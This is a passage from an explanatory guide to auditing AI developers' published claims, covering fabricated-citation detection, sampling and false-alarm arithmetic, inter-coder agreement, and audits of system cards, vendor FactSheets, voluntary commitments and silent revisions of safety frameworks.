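Claims in words are harder to check than numbers. Fang and colleagues conclude that current AI tools can help detect invented citations but can't yet verify that a source supports a claim. They cite a test in which an AI agent had to identify the paper that a passage was referring to. The agent succeeded 35.3% of the time, and people 69.7%. Identifying a paper is different from judging whether it supports a claim, and newer models may do better, but there is no figure for claims in words comparable to the 92% for numbers.

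A general-purpose chatbot can also flag real citations as fake. In a test of the citation checker CiteAudit, GPT-5.2 caught many forgeries but flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this rate may no longer hold. It is still worth asking how often a tool flags legitimate citations, because advertisements for detectors tend to emphasize the share of fakes they catch.

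### How many references to check

Suppose 6 of a document's 67 references are fabricated, the minimum in the South African case, and a reviewer opens 10 at random. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The chance that the reviewer finds at least one fabrication is 1 minus the chance that all 10 come from the 61 sound references:

*1 − C(61, 10)/C(67, 10) ≈ 0.64*

Checking 20 raises the chance to 89%. A Cabinet office with one afternoon would probably have found the problem before publication.

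| Fabricated references among 67 | Chance of finding one in 10 checks | Chance of finding one in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 39% | 66% |
| 6 | 64% | 89% |

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that a document contains no fabricated references. Checking a sample is still a reasonable first test for a reader deciding whether a document deserves more time. The people who publish a national policy have more reason to check every reference, since one bad reference can discredit the whole document. Checking all 67 at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours, which is little compared with a delay of almost a year.

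### False alarms

Running a detector on every reference looks like a way to avoid sampling. Suppose the detector catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of sound references. In the same document, it would on average raise:

*6 × 0.95 = 5.7 true alarms*

*61 × 0.10 = 6.1 false alarms*

About half of the flagged references would therefore be sound, even though the detector is 95% accurate. The detector would still be useful, because a person would need to check only about 12 references instead of 67. However, if its errors are independent, it would miss at least one of the six fabrications about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

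The ratio of false alarms to correct flags gets much worse when fabrications are rare. İlter's re-audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. The same detector would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 900 other references, or 73 false alarms for every correct flag. Publishing the number of flags as the number of fabrications would repeat the mistake in İlter's original audit on a similar scale.

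Checkers should ask the author about a flagged reference before accusing them of misconduct. A real but obscure report can fail every automatic search, and the author can settle the matter by sending a copy. Even a confirmed fabrication shows only that nobody verified the reference. Retraction Watch reported that the publisher PLOS doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. Taylor & Francis returns affected articles to their authors and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the citations.

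Writers can prevent most of this work by taking reference details from the publisher's own page, even when an AI tool suggested the source, and saving the supporting passage when they first open the source. They will then notice a fabricated reference because it has no publisher's page, and whoever reviews the draft can start at the third check.

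## Auditing the claims in a published document

An audit applies the checks from the earlier sections to many claims at once, often from several documents, and reports what percentage pass. Other people then quote the percentage, so the auditor has to show which claims it included, what counted as a pass, and how closely two coders agreed.

### The procedure

1. **Choose the documents by a written rule.** An example is "the latest system card from each company that signed the White House Accord, as of 1 December 2026". An auditor who chooses after reading can get almost any result. Save a copy of each file too, because developers sometimes change a text without giving it a new version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found nine such replacements among developers' safety frameworks.
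2. **Sample the claims.** List every claim, then code them all or draw a random sample. If the claims are independent, 100 of them give a 95% margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, and 400 give about 5.
3. **Code each claim on a fixed scale,** with rules for borderline cases.
4. **Have two people code independently.** Each records the passage behind every code, and they don't compare notes until both have finished.
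5. **Measure their agreement,** and only then settle the differences.
6. **Let the author reply.** Send the developer its rows before publication. It may point to an appendix that both coders missed. If it offers evidence that the public can't see, record this in a separate column and leave the code alone, because the audit is about what readers can check.
7. **Publish the whole table,** with the quotation and reason for each code. Readers who would have drawn a line elsewhere can then recount.

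Rules for scoring borderline cases can be very specific. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) checks whether a paper identifies the software environment used to test agents. It gives full credit for a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents but only partial credit for a name tag, because someone could later attach the same tag to different contents.

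Each claim needs one code for whether an outsider can check it and another for whether the evidence supports it. A third code, for importance, helps the auditor interpret the totals. The table shows how to code an invented claim that a released model refused 97% of 400 malware requests.

| Question | Possible codes | Code and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, in part, no | In part: the card gives the scoring rules but not the requests |
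| Does the published evidence support it? | Yes, in part, no, can't tell | Yes: Appendix C reports 388 refusals by the released model |
| Does a main conclusion depend on it? | Yes, no | Yes: the release decision cites it |

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale with eight categories, including the threat, the test evidence, the safeguards and the plan for updating the claim. The auditor gives each category 0 to 4 points, and the weighted total is out of 100. The auditor separately labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low, so a well-organised card whose evidence is all internal could get a high score with low confidence. A redaction can get partial credit if the document explains it, but an unexplained omission gets little or none.

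### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two people code 100 claims as checkable or not.

| | Coder B: checkable | Coder B: not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: checkable** | 20 | 12 |
| **Coder A: not checkable** | 8 | 60 |

They agree on 80 claims, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Coder A calls 32% of claims checkable and coder B 28%, so two people who coded at random at those rates would still agree about 58% of the time (0.32 × 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.72). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this share. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance:

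*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The disagreements also affect the audit's main result, which is 20% if it counts only claims that both people called checkable and 40% if it counts claims that at least one of them did.

Raw agreement misleads most when nearly every item belongs in one category. In one of Zhu's checks, two sets of codes agreed on 93% of items, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43. Because 93% of the items shared a single code, guessing would have produced almost as much agreement. Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

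Two coders can nearly always settle their differences by talking, which gives each claim a final code but doesn't show that a third person would have chosen the same one. If agreement is low before they talk, the auditor should rewrite the unclear rule and have both people code a fresh sample.

### Two audits in 2026

In a proof-of-concept audit, Chaudhury scored each of 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. The audit found 13 of the claims (21%) directly verifiable.

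The three most common failures were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test protocol, and no access to the context of the evaluation. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address them. A developer could fix the first two by adding a few paragraphs, but the third requires giving outsiders the test questions or the testing environment.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* covered more claims and a different set of documents, including reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that tests many developers' models.

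| | Chaudhury | Mahule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 61 | 412, on safety, evaluation and alignment |
| Documents | 16 artifacts from 12 model creators | 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 HELM reports |
| Question | Can an outsider validate the claim from what the developer released? | How well supported is the claim? |
| Scale | Six fields on reproducibility | Three points, based on OECD policy |
| Main result | 21% directly verifiable | 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated |

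These figures are not directly comparable with Chaudhury's, so they don't show that disclosure is nearly twice as good as Chaudhury found. A claim can be well supported without being reproducible. For example, a card might report 388 refusals in 400 attempts, explain the scoring and cite an outside review, but withhold the requests, so nobody could run the test again. The documents also differ. Hugging Face hosts models from all kinds of developers, and HELM's staff write about tests of other people's models, which they have less reason to flatter.

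Of Mahule's safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Across all claims, 38.1% were well supported, and the share is higher still when the safety claims are excluded. The safety claims probably did worse partly because many of them concern the absence of a danger or rely on private tests.

#### How precise are the percentages?

Chaudhury's sample is small. With 13 successes in 61, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 33%, so "about a fifth" is a fairer summary than "21%", which suggests too much precision.

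Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8%, obtained by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result for many random resamples of the data. The ordinary formula for 412 independent claims gives almost the same range:

*38.1 ± 1.96 × √(0.381 × 0.619/412) × 100 ≈ 38.1 ± 4.7 points*

But claims from the same document aren't independent. The same team wrote them, and a team that leaves out scoring rules once will probably do so again. Let *m* be the average number of claims per document and *ρ* the correlation between claims in the same document. The variance then grows by a factor of roughly:

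*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Mahule's sample had about 4.5 claims from each of 92 documents. A modest correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same document would multiply the variance by 1.7 and widen the interval to about 32–44%. The same correlation would widen Chaudhury's interval to about 11–36%. An auditor can account for this correlation by resampling whole documents instead of single claims.

These intervals don't account for coding mistakes or an unrepresentative choice of documents. A larger sample would narrow the intervals without fixing either problem.

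### What vendors tell public buyers

Governments buy most of their AI systems from private companies and depend heavily on what the sellers tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments (not the research centre called GovAI), has written a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors. More than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

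Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. They settled disagreements by discussion. Vendors scored best on explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting a 3. On training data, 22 got a 1, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods".

Performance claims were no better. Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number without describing the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70–90% cut in report-writing time.

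The interviews help explain the scores. Completed FactSheets go into a searchable public registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Vendors also worry that competitors will get their answers through public records laws. Many build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. A low score can therefore mean that the vendor is withholding information or doesn't have it. A buyer can find out which by asking. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start that conversation, and advise the coalition against certifying products based on the answers alone. The coalition's reviewers mainly check forms for completeness, not accuracy.

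In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), German researchers score upstream developers' documentation on 21 questions, most of them drawn from the transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice. One researcher did most of the scoring, a second scored a subset, and an automated agent scored everything separately. This takes less work than full double coding, but the second researcher can't catch errors outside the subset. The full table of scores is public, with reasons and sources.

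*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models, 18 of them from organisations that had signed the Code. The signatories were more open overall, but almost entirely because they explained better how customers may use their models. They were no more open about training data or computing costs, so a buyer can't rely on a signature for information about either.

### Scoring companies against their own commitments

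In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most carefully documented check of whether the companies kept them. These commitments predate the 2026 Accord.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and wrote criteria for them. For example, to meet the indicator "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and released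 every score with its justification.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13.3%). Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had one of the worst results, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

Because the data are so complete, a reader can test the study's own numbers:

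- **Agreement.** The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which the researchers call substantial. If each awarded a point about half the time, chance alone would give 50%, and kappa would be about 0.51. That is moderate, and it partly reflects how vague the commitments are.
- **Average.** The paper gives a mean of 53.3%, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%.
- **Weight security.** The paper gives both 17% and 22.9% as the average. Three companies met two of the three indicators, which was the best result, and 11 met none. If the other two companies met one each, the average is 8 of 48, or 17%. Even with two each it would be only 21%, so 22.9% can't be right.

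These slips don't change the findings, but a reader who quotes the weight-security figure should use 17%.

The 16 companies averaged 92.2% on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, their best result. But eight of them don't make models that generate audio or images, and they generally got the points anyway under the rubric. The eight that do averaged 83.9%. A "not applicable" code would have kept the other eight out of the average.

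A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since most of the commitments didn't require publication.

#### How demanding are the promises?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies define safety, choose the criteria, judge whether they have met them, and revise the commitments, all on their own. An audit that scores a company's compliance therefore also needs a separate score for the commitments themselves.

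*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would get 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that a competitor has already made. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company could score well without doing what its framework says.

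The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven experts gave the grades, and each decided how to weight the indicators. Experts can notice problems that a checklist misses, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can therefore inspect the evidence but can't recalculate the final grades.

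Under SB 53, one well-documented failure to keep a promise could have legal consequences that a low average would not. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though this accusation is not a legal finding. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

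#### When the promises change

An auditor who works only from a company's current framework will miss any commitment the company has dropped. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered who had to act, what triggered the duty, the duty's scope, strength or consequence, or what the company would disclose. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each material change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

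Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as substantially faster AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. It deleted the number and the dates but described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

The company published accounts of eight of the revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. The accounts left out 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% only vaguely, for example by naming a group of commitments without explaining how they had changed. Zhu adds the two together to get a "silent revision rate" of 64%. The rate was higher for weakened commitments (70%) than for strengthened ones (52%).

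The coding is less certain than the tracing. An AI model did the first pass and Zhu decided the disputed cases, but no second person coded anything. When two other AI models coded a sample, their alpha against Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, which is below Krippendorff's minimum. Their codes gave silent rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's. The overall rate also depends on the unit, falling from 64% to 49% if each section of a framework counts once. The direction of the findings stayed the same in these tests, so "most changes weakened commitments, and companies often didn't clearly announce them" is safer to quote than any one percentage.

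California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Auditors could then update their tables without comparing two long documents line by line.

### What the scores can't show

An unverifiable claim may still be true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Companies can have reason to withhold evidence, most clearly on security, where a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure is possible. An assessor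 with confidential access can settle more of these claims, though such access has its own pressures. METR's assessors disclose in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that they left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

A verifiable claim may be trivial. Suppose one system card makes ten claims. Eight are about matters such as supported languages and price, and anyone can check them. The other two are about biological weapons, and nobody outside the company can check them. A second card makes four claims, all about biological weapons, and outsiders can check two. The first card scores 80% and the second 50%, yet only the second gives readers any evidence they can check about the serious risk. The table therefore needs a code for importance, so that the auditor can give a separate percentage for the claims that a main conclusion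 depends on.

Scoring may also encourage developers to claim less. If a card makes 20 claims and readers can check eight, it scores 40%. The developer can raise the score to 80% by deleting ten of the uncheckable claims, without releasing any new evidence. Stelling and colleagues expect public scores to encourage better practice because reputation affects hiring and relations with regulators, but the same concern for reputation could make deletion attractive. Companies also have a legal reason to be brief. The lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that anyone may now compare a company's AI disclosures with what it tells investors and customers, and that differences can lead to lawsuits.

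An auditor can reduce the incentive to delete claims by also scoring each document against a fixed list of questions, as Wang and colleagues did, so that a document gets no credit for questions it doesn't answer. Publishing the number of claims beside the percentage also helps. Readers can see from "8 of 10, previously 8 of 20" that the document now makes fewer claims, which they couldn't see from "80%, up from 40%".

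It also helps to list the claims the developer has removed since the last version, with its explanation for each. Some deletions make a card more accurate, and an audit shouldn't penalise them. For example, a developer might remove "reliably refuses requests for malware" after the model fails a new test.
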